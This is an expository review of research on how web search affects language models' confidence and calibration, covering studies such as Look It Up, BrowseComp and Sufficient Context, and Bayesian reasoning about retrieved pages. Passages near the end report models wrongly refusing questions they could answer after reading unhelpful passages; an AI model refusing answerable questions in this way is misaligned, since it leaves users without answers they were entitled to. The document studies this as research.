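All three models were far too confident both before and after the work. The forecasts ranked the tasks slightly better than the reviews did, even though the reviewers had more information. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after.

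One task suggests how a review could make an estimate worse. A model gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the change depended on the exact name of a browser setting, which it couldn't check. Once it had plausible code to review, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed. Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, but it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates about equally for good and bad work, so it didn't help that model tell them apart.

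*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also found overconfidence in every model tested. In the first experiment, models predicted their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance, but newer and larger models weren't generally better at this, apart from a trend among Claude models.

In the second experiment, each model was offered nine tasks, one at a time, and earned $1 for each accepted task it completed and lost $1 for each it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them. After seeing its results, Claude Sonnet 3.5 began accepting only about half of the offers and made more money, although it got no better at ranking the tasks by how likely it was to succeed. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Every model's choices were fairly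 sensible given its stated probabilities, so the main problem was that those probabilities were too high. A search agent with the same fault would start too many searches that fail and promise users answers it couldn't find.

The third experiment gives little support to the idea that earlier estimates rank tasks better. Ten models gave an estimate after every action on longer coding tasks, and four were significantly better at separating success from failure at the end than after the first action. But the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

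All of this evidence comes from coding tasks, where success depends mostly on the agent's own skill. A search also depends on what other people have published, and an agent could misjudge its skill but not what has been published, or the reverse. These figures are a reason to test an agent's confidence that a search will succeed before relying on it, but they don't show how far off that confidence is.

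### An experiment on findability

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether a model can tell, before searching, which answers the web contains. A test could use questions that the model almost never answers correctly from memory. Skilled searchers would be able to find half of the answers online but not the other half, which the tester would know from private records. The two sets of questions should match in subject and apparent obscurity. For example, one question might ask who chairs a chess federation and another who repairs its office printer.

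Before any search, the model would give three probabilities in separate conversations: that it could answer from memory, that the answer is online, and that it would answer correctly after searching. A random half of these conversations would offer a search tool, with nothing else changed. The question about memory would explicitly rule out using the tool.

Memory confidence should be near zero for both halves and shouldn't change when the tool is available. If it rose, the model would be counting the web as part of its own memory, as Ward's participants seemed to do after searching. The model's estimated probability that the answer is online should be higher for the findable half. An AUROC near 0.5 between the halves would mean that these estimates were no better than chance at distinguishing findable answers from unfindable ones.

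The tester would then let the model search several times per question to check the third probability. Some runs should remove the pages that contain the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses this method to test whether agents discover answers or only look for confirmation of what they already recall. When a model half remembers an answer, a successful search may depend heavily on memory, and look-up confidence should then fall less when those pages are removed.

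## How stated confidence changes when search is switched on

Switching on search changes both an assistant's answers and its confidence, and calibration error depends on both. The error can rise because the assistant becomes overconfident, because its answers get worse, or because its answers improve but its stated confidence doesn't rise enough to match. In the federation example, an assistant that searched but still stated 60% confidence would be right 88% of the time, and its ECE would rise from zero to 0.28.

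Several studies report that search makes models' calibration worse, and some attribute this to overconfidence. The published figures don't always support that explanation. Expected calibration error (ECE) can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, because it takes the absolute value of each gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

### Better answers, worse scores

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, put 783 factual questions to GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, once with built-in web search off and once with it on. The questions were about fixed facts from before the models' training cutoffs, such as who was president of India's Constituent Assembly in late 1947. The models gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. With search on, they could choose to search up to twice per question. A revised version from August 2026 added GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

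| Model | Search | Accuracy | Share wrong | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | Off | 52.3% | 0.477 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5-mini | On | 84.6% | 0.154 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 41.4% | 0.586 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 74.7% | 0.253 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

Both models became much more accurate, and both calibration scores got much worse. Kale concludes that the models become systematically overconfident when they can search.

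For the revised version, two annotators sorted samples of failed searches, including 150 per model from these questions, by the earliest step that went wrong. Some failures began with the query. Asked who headed the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, one model searched for "OKF CEO" and named a later chief executive. Other failures came from poor sources. One model named Samora Machel as president of Mozambique in 1996 because it relied on a newspaper article from 1975. In the rest, the model had adequate evidence but misused it. One cited a list of Olympic host cities and still named Tokyo, rather than Paris, as the latest host of the Summer Games.

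The scores in the table are too bad for overconfidence to explain, though the model could easily have been too confident in each example, since it had a plausible answer and a reputable page to go with it.

### Why some right answers must have carried low confidence

Stated confidence can't exceed 100%, so in any bin of answers it can exceed accuracy by at most the share of those answers that are wrong. Across all bins, overconfidence can therefore add no more to the expected calibration error (ECE) than the overall share of wrong answers, which was 0.154 for GPT-5-mini with search. The reported ECE is 0.27, so at least 0.116 of it must come from bins where accuracy was higher than stated confidence. This means GPT-5-mini's average confidence was at most about 88%, only four percentage points above its accuracy.

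The Brier score supports the same conclusion without depending on bins. If GPT-5-mini had stated 100% confidence in every answer, its squared error would have been 0 on each right answer and 1 on each wrong one, for a score of 0.154. Its actual score was 0.310. Wrong answers contributed at most 0.154 of that, so right answers contributed at least 0.156, as much as if each had been stated at about 57% confidence. By the same reasoning, Haiku 4.5's right answers contributed at least 0.077 of its 0.33.

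The models may have kept basing their confidence on what they remembered, even after search had improved their answers. With search off, GPT-5-mini's ECE of 0.10 means its average confidence was within ten points of its accuracy, or between 42% and 62%. If it had stated the same confidence with search on, when it was right 85% of the time, its average confidence would have been 22 to 42 points too low, which is consistent with the reported ECE of 0.27.

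The Brier score can also get worse when search corrects an answer but the stated confidence stays low. A wrong answer stated at confidence c has a squared error of c², which becomes (1 − c)² if search corrects the answer and the confidence stays the same. At 19% confidence, the error rises from 0.04 to 0.66. Search raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 32 percentage points. If the answers behind that gain kept an average confidence of 19%, the overall score would have risen from 0.11 to 0.31, as reported. For Haiku 4.5, an average confidence of 26% would match the reported change.

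Such low figures are believable because GPT-5-mini's confidence with search off separated right answers from wrong ones very well. Its Brier score was 0.11, compared with 0.25 for stating 52% every time. Kale also simulated searching only when this confidence was below a threshold, which did better than searching on the same number of randomly chosen questions.

### What the prompt asked for

The wording of the prompts only weakly supports the memory explanation. In the 2025 version, the prompt without search asked how confident the model was "in your factual knowledge that led to the answer", while the prompt with search asked for a confidence score for the answer provided. If the models took both requests literally, they reported confidence in their memory without search and confidence in their answer with it, so the two ECEs measure different things.

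The revised version describes a single prompt, which asks for "your confidence in the answer" without mentioning searching or whether to take the pages into account. Both versions report the same scores for GPT-5-mini, so it isn't clear which wording produced them. An error in extracting the confidence figures from the replies, such as recording a missing figure as zero, could also make correct answers look underconfident.

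Kale checked whether wording mattered by asking GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence in two slightly different ways on 100 questions. The two sets of figures were closely correlated (0.84 to 0.88). But neither wording specifies whether the model should rate its memory or its evidence, so the check doesn't show which it rated. The correlation would also be the same if one wording lowered every figure by 20 points.

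The underlying counts are also inconsistent. In a separate table of the 681 questions on which GPT-5-mini used search, search corrected 295 wrong answers and made 33 right answers wrong, while 210 stayed right and 143 stayed wrong. That makes 176 wrong answers with search, but the reported accuracy of 84.6% on 783 questions implies only about 121. In the revised version, the corresponding tables for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 don't match their reported accuracies either, which makes those models' results hard to interpret.

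The case against a pure overconfidence explanation holds for either count. Even if GPT-5-mini was right on only 505 of those 681 questions (74%), stating 100% confidence every time would have scored 0.26 on them, still better than 0.31.

A second set of 288 questions covered facts that had changed since training, such as who is now finance minister of South Sudan. Memory confidence should be near zero on these questions, whereas answer confidence should be high when a search goes well. GPT-5-mini got 68% of them right and Haiku 4.5 got 61%, but Kale didn't ask for confidence on this set. Average confidence near zero would have meant that the models were rating their memory, while an average well above 70% would have been clear evidence of overconfidence.

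### Search results and error messages

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of two tools on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. It had a search tool for factual questions and a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, for maths problems. They tested the model without tools, with a prompt explaining how to use the tool, and after using reinforcement learning to train it to use the tool. For each dataset, they averaged the model's confidence in its wrong answers, counting only questions it got wrong in all three conditions. The table gives that average, with accuracy on the whole dataset in brackets.

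| Dataset | Tool | No tool | Tool, by prompting | Tool, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

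Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while the code interpreter made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, although a program that runs can still compute the wrong thing. A search engine nearly always returns something, and the results tend to share words with the query whether or not they answer the question. The model may then treat having searched as due diligence and assume that the text it found contains the answer.

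This is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate feedback as the cause. The two tools were tested on different subjects, and the model was already about 97% confident in its wrong answers to maths problems, so its confidence had little room to rise. When the researchers merely prompted it to use code, it solved fewer problems than with no tool at all. Its lower confidence could be a reaction to programs that kept failing. A more direct test would use the same questions and change only the search tool, so that it sometimes reported finding nothing relevant.

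The effect of search is also hard to separate from the effect of training. Prompting the model to search raised its confidence in wrong answers by only 0.02 on Natural Questions and 0.05 on HotpotQA. The rest of the increase came after training that rewarded right answers, and Xuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such rewards encouraged guessing and worsened calibration.

Confidence in answers that are still wrong after a search can rise without any miscalibration, as with the students who searched for health information. This can happen even when the same questions are compared before and after the search. In the federation example, the assistant is wrong both before and after searching in 96 of 1,000 cases. Its confidence stays at 60% in the 80 cases where it found no page and rises to 97% in the other 16, so its average confidence across the 96 rises from 60% to 66%.

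Qwen2.5-3B was overconfident when it could search. After training, its expected calibration error (ECE) on Natural Questions was 0.528. It was probably even more overconfident without search. If its confidence without tools averaged 0.88 on both right and wrong answers, that was about 72 points above its accuracy of 15.5%, which implies an ECE of about 0.72. On this estimate, calibration error on Natural Questions fell once the model could search, even though its confidence in wrong answers rose. On HotpotQA, the same method gives an estimated ECE of 0.67 without search, close to the reported 0.699 with it.

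The paper also compares the same trained agent using two different search sources. On 1,000 short factual questions, the agent was right 34.8% of the time with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.61. With live web search, it was right 76.2% of the time, and its ECE was a little over 0.2. An agent that said it was 96% or 97% confident almost regardless of what it found would produce both results. Live search reduced calibration error mainly by bringing the agent's accuracy closer to its high stated confidence.

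All of this comes from one small model. Xuan and colleagues also trained agents with up to 7 billion parameters to state confidence more accurately, and they note that the pattern might change in larger models.

### Confidence after dozens of searches

BrowseComp (2025) has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web, and asks agents to state a confidence with each answer. According to Xuan and colleagues, BrowseComp found higher calibration error in agents with tools than in models without them. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) reported the same trend on 289 questions about the Chinese web. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, whose calibration error rose from 59% to 65% with search.

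DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also fell with search, from 23.2% to 7.6%. Its average confidence with search was at most about 73%, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error. Without search, its average confidence was about 82% if the model was overconfident at every level. So its confidence probably fell when it searched, but by less than its accuracy did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unreliable pages overrode better answers from memory.

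The comparison wasn't a clean test of search. DeepSeek's search product retrieved pages only once per question, and annotators typed the questions into its public interface. Models without search were given an extra instruction in their prompts to answer from their own knowledge instead of refusing. The effect of search also varied across systems. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches repeatedly, had a calibration error of only 9%, and 42.9% of its answers were right.

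The grading prompt, which Zhou and colleagues took from BrowseComp, could inflate some of these errors because it has the grader record 100% confidence when a reply gives no confidence figure. This could matter for search products, which Zhou and colleagues say follow instructions less precisely than plain models.

Ou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseConf*, had DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b answer BrowseComp questions after long searches and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Almost no answers given below 70% confidence were right, and at most 53% were right at 90% to 94% confidence. Above 95%, each model's accuracy was more than twice its average.

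The agents' stated confidence was far too high, but answers given with higher confidence were more likely to be correct. Ou and colleagues therefore had an agent try again whenever its confidence was below a threshold chosen on other questions. If it hadn't reached the threshold after ten attempts, it gave its most confident answer. This raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 33.8% to 52.1% with an average of 3.8 attempts, while taking the most common answer from ten attempts gave only 47.5%. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy rose from 29.5% to 41.3% with an average of 5.7 attempts, compared with 36.7% for the most common answer from ten.

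The prompt in this study asked unambiguously for answer confidence, which makes the overconfidence easier to interpret than in *Look It Up*. But it also told the agents to assume every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find one. An agent that has found nothing must then guess, which may be why answers given with less than 70% confidence were almost always wrong. The same assumption could have raised confidence in the other answers, since an agent that assumes an answer exists has more reason to accept its best candidate.

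### How much newer models differ

Results on the live web depend on the search engine as well as the model. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, therefore gave agents 830 of the BrowseComp questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents to search. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, tested newer models on the same questions and documents. The table shows results from both studies with the same retriever.

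| Model | Study | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | Chen and colleagues | 35.4% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Chen and colleagues | 36.1% | 12.8% |
| o3 | Chen and colleagues | 63.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5 | Chen and colleagues | 70.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Lu and colleagues | 38.1% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Lu and colleagues | 38.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Lu and colleagues | 64.7% | 11.9% |

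Four of these models answered 35% to 39% of the questions correctly, but their calibration errors ranged from 13% to 55%. The studies used different graders, which seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Searching for hard answers doesn't always lead to severe overconfidence, since Opus 4 largely avoided it while being no more accurate than GPT-4.1. Neither study ran the models without search, so these figures don't show how search affected their confidence.

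Harder searches seem to increase calibration error. Lu and colleagues also translated the supporting documents into other languages while keeping the questions in English. When each question's documents were all in one assigned language, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 42.3%, and its calibration error rose from 11.9% to 19.4%. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 38.1% to 15.2%, and its calibration error rose from 42.5% to 57.5%. Both agents searched more often than before but didn't recover the lost accuracy.

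These results imply that average confidence with the translated documents was at most about 62% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 73% for GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's limit is below its accuracy on the original documents, so its average confidence must have been lower than that accuracy would have justified. It may have lowered its confidence because the search was going badly, or simply because the documents were in an unfamiliar language.

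The calibration figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are among the newest for a model with search. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for the leading models of late 2026. Calibration improved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, so those leading models may not share the severe overconfidence of some older agents.

### Rating the same claim with and without search

Most of these comparisons let the model change its answer when it searches, so its two confidence figures may concern different claims. Forecasting avoids this problem if the model gives a probability for the same event each time. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) asked ten models for the probability of the event in each of 150 prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. The models made forecasts at five points in the life of each market, with and without search. They couldn't see the market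 price, which itself works as a forecast, and search results were limited to pages from before the forecast date.

Search improved the overall Brier score of all ten models. For example, GPT-5.2's score was about 39% worse than the market's without search and 25% worse with it. This is good evidence that search can make a model's probabilities more accurate when the claim stays the same. It doesn't prove that calibration improved, because the Brier score also rewards resolution.

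Search still made scores worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point. On political markets, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search but was 48% worse with it. The size of that effect is uncertain because there were only 30 political markets, each counted five times, and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals. But the model rated the same events in both conditions, so its probabilities did become less accurate on these markets, whether because the pages were poor or because the model used them poorly.

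In an older paper, *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024), a system that judged whether statements were true reported more uncertainty and was better calibrated with web search on. This is further evidence that search doesn't always make models overconfident.

Some research uses "confidence calibration" for a different task. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave models sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked which confidence label, from low to very high, the experts had attached. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label 48.7% of the time without search and 89.3% with it. The reports are public and print the label directly after the sentence, so a search could find it. The result measures how well a model can report the experts' confidence, and it isn't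 evidence that search makes a model's confidence in its own answers better calibrated.

A calibration figure means little without the exact prompt the model received. If the assistant can search, the prompt should specify whether the model is to report its confidence in what it remembers or in its final answer. Researchers should also publish average confidence alongside accuracy. For GPT-5-mini, this would show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident on average once it could search.

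## From what the retrieved pages say to what is true

An assistant can be certain that a page names A and still doubt that A chairs the federation. Answer confidence concerns the second claim, so the assistant has to judge how much more likely it was to find such a page if A is the chair than if someone else is. In the federation example, a search has a 76% chance of returning a page naming A if A is the chair, and a 4% chance if B is. Finding such a page therefore multiplies the odds that A is the chair by 19, raising the probability from 0.60 to 0.97.

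That factor of 19 doesn't depend on how clearly the page is worded. An old list may name A as clearly as last week's announcement from the federation, but the list would look the same if B had since taken over. An assistant that reported only how well the text supports its answer would give the same figure for both pages, which would be too high for the list.

### Whether the pages contain an answer

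The assistant needs to know whether a page answers the question before asking whether the page is right. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Plausible" means an answer of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Text with two conflicting answers is insufficient unless it also gives a way to choose between them.

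The definition of sufficient context deliberately includes text that gives a false answer. This allows a program to judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human judgements on 93% of 115 difficult examples. It also means that a page naming last year's chair can be sufficient context for a question about who the chair is now, even though the name is wrong.

Strong models from 2024 declined fewer questions when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of that drop was appropriate, since the documents answered some of the questions. But when the documents didn't contain enough information, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

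But declining whenever the text is insufficient would be a poor rule, because models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. They remembered the answer, filled in a missing link or guessed right on a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency judgement with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer. In some tests, this made the answers more than 10% more accurate than using confidence alone, while in others the sufficiency judgement added nothing.

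Giving a model an explicit option to decline doesn't solve the problem. Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, told GPT-4o-mini to reply "unanswerable" if the five retrieved documents lacked the answer. On Natural Questions, when no document contained the benchmark's answer, the model replied "unanswerable" in 44% of cases, gave a wrong answer in 54%, and gave the right answer in 2%.

### How different results should change the figure

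The table shows what an assistant that starts with a probability of 0.60 for A should conclude from various search results, if every page is 95% reliable and there are no other clues.

| Search result | Odds on A multiplied by | Probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One page naming A | 19 | 0.97 |
| Two independent pages naming A | 361 | 0.998 |
| Two pages naming A, one copied from the other | 19 | 0.97 |
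| One page naming A and one naming B | 1 | 0.60 |
| One page naming A and two independent pages naming B | 1/19 | 0.07 |
| One page naming A and two naming B, one of these copied from the other | 1 | 0.60 |
| Unrelated pages that a tester chose | 1 | 0.60 |

Ten sites that repeat one press release count as one page. The assistant often can't tell whether a page is a copy. If it thinks the second page naming A is as likely to be a copy as to be independent, it should be 98% confident in A. Shared mistakes can help it identify copies, because two careful writers would agree on the right name anyway but are unlikely to misspell it the same way unless one copied the other.

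Two equally reliable pages that disagree cancel out, leaving the assistant with what it believed from memory. In practice, two pages are rarely equally reliable, because they have different dates. When a new person takes over a job, accurate pages from before and after the change contradict each other, and the later one is the better guide to who holds the job now.

An old page can be accurate and still lead to a wrong answer. Suppose that after reading a page, the assistant is 97% sure that A was the chair three years ago, and there is a 30% chance that the chair has changed since. The probability that A is the chair today is then about 0.97 × 0.70, or 68%, ignoring the small chance that A left and came back.

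*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) proposes five rules for how a model's uncertainty should change after it reads a document. If the model keeps its answer, its uncertainty should fall when the document supports that answer, rise when the document contradicts it, and stay about the same when the document is irrelevant. If the model switches answers, its uncertainty should fall when the document supports the new answer and rise when the document supports the old one.

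The rules assume that documents are true and don't contradict one another. When pages can be wrong, the rule for a supported switch can fail. An assistant that is 90% sure of A and then reads a page naming B should switch to B with 68% confidence, so its confidence should fall even though the page supports its new answer. The rule for irrelevant documents also needs care, because an assistant that searches for a fact and finds only irrelevant pages learns something from the failed search.

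### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a user asks whether A resigned in the past month, and the assistant initially thinks there is a 10% chance of it. If A did resign, there is a 50% chance that somebody published a report, and an 80% chance that a search would find the report if it exists. A search would therefore reveal a real resignation 40% of the time. If h is the initial probability of a resignation and d is the chance that a search would reveal it, then

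P(resigned | nothing found) = h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h).

Here that is 0.06 / 0.96, or about 6%. (The formula assumes that nobody publishes a false report of a resignation.)

The failed search is much stronger evidence that no report exists than that A didn't resign. It lowered the chance that a report exists from 5% to 0.01 / 0.96, or about 1%. That is a drop of about four fifths, while the chance of a resignation fell by less than two fifths. Even if the search had been certain to find any published report, finding nothing would leave a 5% chance that A had resigned without anyone writing about it.

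The result depends heavily on how public the event would be. If the question were about a prime minister, a search would reveal a resignation perhaps 99% of the time, and finding nothing would cut a 10% chance of resignation to about 0.1%. The search must also have worked, because an error message or an empty page from a broken search engine is no evidence either way.

### What models do with unhelpful pages

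Soudani and colleagues had two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, answer each question ten times and measured how much the answers differed. One measure is roughly a count of the different answers. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, Mistral averaged 4.2 on this measure without documents. It averaged 1.1 with a document chosen to be relevant and also 1.1 with an irrelevant one. A tester who treated agreement as confidence would conclude that the irrelevant document was as informative as the relevant one.

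For Llama 2, the same measure fell from 4.3 to 2.3 when the researchers added an irrelevant document. It hardly moved (2.27 to 2.22) on questions where the model gave the same answer with and without the document, so nearly all the fall must have come from questions where the answer changed. On those questions, the model may have picked up a wrong answer from the text each time, or replied each time that the text contained no answer. Ten such replies would match, but that wouldn't make any particular answer more likely to be true.

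Soudani and colleagues adjusted Llama 2's uncertainty scores by using a separate model to check whether the retrieved document supported the answer. This raised the AUROC of one measure on Natural Questions from 0.67 to 0.76. But the check would also pass an answer copied from an out-of-date page.

Stated confidence has similar problems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters three Wikipedia passages per question and asked them to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Expected calibration error (ECE), averaged across four benchmarks, ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and the retriever.

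Those errors could have had many causes, so the researchers also varied the passages directly, using two of the models and two of the benchmarks. Each question came with a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Passages supporting a wrong answer increased calibration error the most. The models' average confidence stayed about the same with these passages, so the increase must have come mainly from lower accuracy. Passages that were merely on the same topic as the question, or unrelated to it, raised average confidence, although they added no evidence.

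Liu, Wang and colleagues propose that a model should fall back on its memory when passages contradict one another, and they later train models to follow this and similar rules. The table gives the same rule for two pages of equal quality that disagree. The rule would be wrong if one page were newer, or if two independent pages agreed against a third. In their experiment, however, the false passages outnumbered the true one, so a model that counted pages would have done badly.

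Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* that a model can also react to unhelpful pages by refusing to answer. They identified questions that Qwen-2.5-7B could usually answer from memory, then gave it either ten passages that resembled the question but lacked the answer, or nine such passages and one with the answer. The table covers only those questions, and the share of right answers is what remains after subtracting the reported refusals and wrong answers.

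| Passages | Right | Wrong | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Ten without the answer | 15% | 50% | 36% |
| One with the answer, nine without | 99% | 1% | 0% |

The unhelpful passages raised refusals by 36 percentage points and wrong answers by 28. Zhou, Huang and colleagues left refusals out of their main calibration tests and found the remaining answers overconfident when no passage contained the answer. So the same passages made one model refuse too readily and left it overconfident in its remaining answers. This is compatible with the results of NOVA, whose controlled test always included a passage with the right answer.

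When retrieved pages have no bearing on a question, the assistant should give the answer it had before, with the same confidence. If a user wants to know who chairs a federation, and the assistant was 60% confident in A before searching, it should still answer A with 60% confidence. Replying only that the pages don't contain the answer would leave this out, though that reply can be reasonable if the user wants to know only what the documents contain. Otherwise, refusing to answer is a mistake, and so is becoming surer of A, because both treat the pages as evidence about who the chair is.

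Recording how confident the model was from memory makes it easier to avoid both. Zhou, Huang and colleagues compared a model's uncertainty before and after it saw the documents, and let it refuse only when neither its memory nor the documents seemed to supply an answer. With ten unhelpful passages, this method reduced wrongful refusals to 28%, from 77% with a simple cutoff on uncertainty after reading, and raised overall accuracy from 44% to 52%.

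The mistake a model makes with retrieved documents depends partly on the model. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave nine models multiple-choice medical questions and recorded the probability each assigned to its top option. Adding three unrelated documents raised that probability for Phi-3.5 from 0.51 to 0.80 on questions it got wrong. For PMC-LLaMA, a model trained on medical text, the same treatment lowered it from 0.53 to 0.31. A document containing the answer lowered PMC-LLaMA's confidence just as much, so the drop is not evidence of sensible caution.

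### Questions that no page settles

Some questions have no answer that a search could find. For *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable ones concern future events or unsolved problems, some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others leave out essential information. On average across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

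More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from 61% to 28%. The other eight lost about 2.5 percentage points on average. For most models, search hurt slightly on unanswerable questions and helped much more on answerable ones.

The content of the pages mattered more than whether the model searched. When all the relevant documents that GPT-4o-mini retrieved seemed to support an answer, it declined only 18% of unanswerable questions. When they all indicated that there was no answer, it declined 91%. (The published table appears to have its column headings swapped, since the figures labelled as accuracy are exactly 0 and 100 in these two rows for every model.)

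Documents of the second kind made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions. People mostly write down what they know and rarely write that nobody knows something. When Xie and colleagues added documents stating that the answer was unknown, correct abstention rose by less than 4 percentage points. Telling the models in the prompt that they could decline to answer raised it by 10 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 1.5 points.

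When asked about a future event, an assistant can give probabilities, which is better than declining to answer. No page can show who will win the federation's election next year, but the assistant can estimate each candidate's chances. Even an excellent forecaster may be unable to justify more than 60% confidence in any candidate, and only information that bears on how people will vote would improve on that.

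The *TimeSeek* forecasting test gives a rough idea of how much doubt a search can remove in such cases. Searching closed just over a third of the gap between GPT-5.2's Brier score and the prediction market's. The rest of the gap was avoidable error, since traders made better forecasts without knowing the outcomes either. The market's error is a better guide to how much uncertainty was unavoidable, though it may overstate the amount, because a forecaster with better information or judgement could beat the market.

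Pages that give different figures for the same quantity may be defining it differently. Suppose one page lists 12,000 members for the federation and another lists 7,000. Both may be right if the first counts everyone on the register and the second counts only people who played a rated game last year. An assistant that treated one page as an error and reported "12,000, 60%" would misdescribe the disagreement. It could be highly confident in each figure under its own definition and unsure only which definition the user meant. When estimates differ under the same definition, as with the number of people who play chess worldwide, a range with a probability makes more sense than a single number.

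Other facts are definite but lost. An exact number of people attended the federation's first meeting, but if nobody wrote it down, no search will find it. The assistant may still be able to narrow the range, for instance from the size of the room. But it can learn almost nothing about the attendance from repeatedly failing to find the number, only something about the records.

### Doubt that someone could reduce

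The usual distinction is that epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, can be reduced, while aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity, cannot. On this view, doubt about the present chair is epistemic and much of the doubt about next year's election is aleatoric.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this division breaks down for agents that can ask questions and look things up. They argue in part that researchers define the terms in conflicting ways. Suppose a model has ruled out every possibility for a coin except that it always lands heads or that it always lands tails. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining possibilities disagree would put it at the maximum, while those who measure it by how many possibilities remain would put it near the minimum.

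Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict as well. If a researcher fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data they collect. The error is irreducible if the model must be a straight line, but a different model would remove it. Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a comparison of many methods on image data in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they carried nearly the same information.

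An assistant can sometimes resolve doubt that looks irreducible from the text it has, by searching or by asking the user a question. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, no amount of knowledge will single out one date, but asking which country they mean would identify the right one. Doubt that looked reducible can also come to look irreducible, when the assistant expects a search to help and it adds nothing.

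Kirchhof and colleagues draw here on Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded in a 2009 paper on engineering models that the labels express a modeller's choice about which uncertainties to try to reduce. An uncertainty's label is therefore not a permanent fact about the world.

The same paper also defends the division because the two terms are widely used, quickly convey a method's purpose, and still help in training, particularly for choosing which examples a model should learn from next. Kirchhof and colleagues accept this defence, and ask researchers who use the terms to define them and explain what the estimates are for.

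Their argument is a strong objection to attaching a permanent label to each doubt, but a weaker objection to the observation that some actions reduce a doubt and others don't. A phone call to the federation would settle who chairs it now but not who will win next year, whatever terms a researcher uses for the two doubts. An assistant can avoid most of the dispute by stating what it has tried and what might still reduce its doubt.

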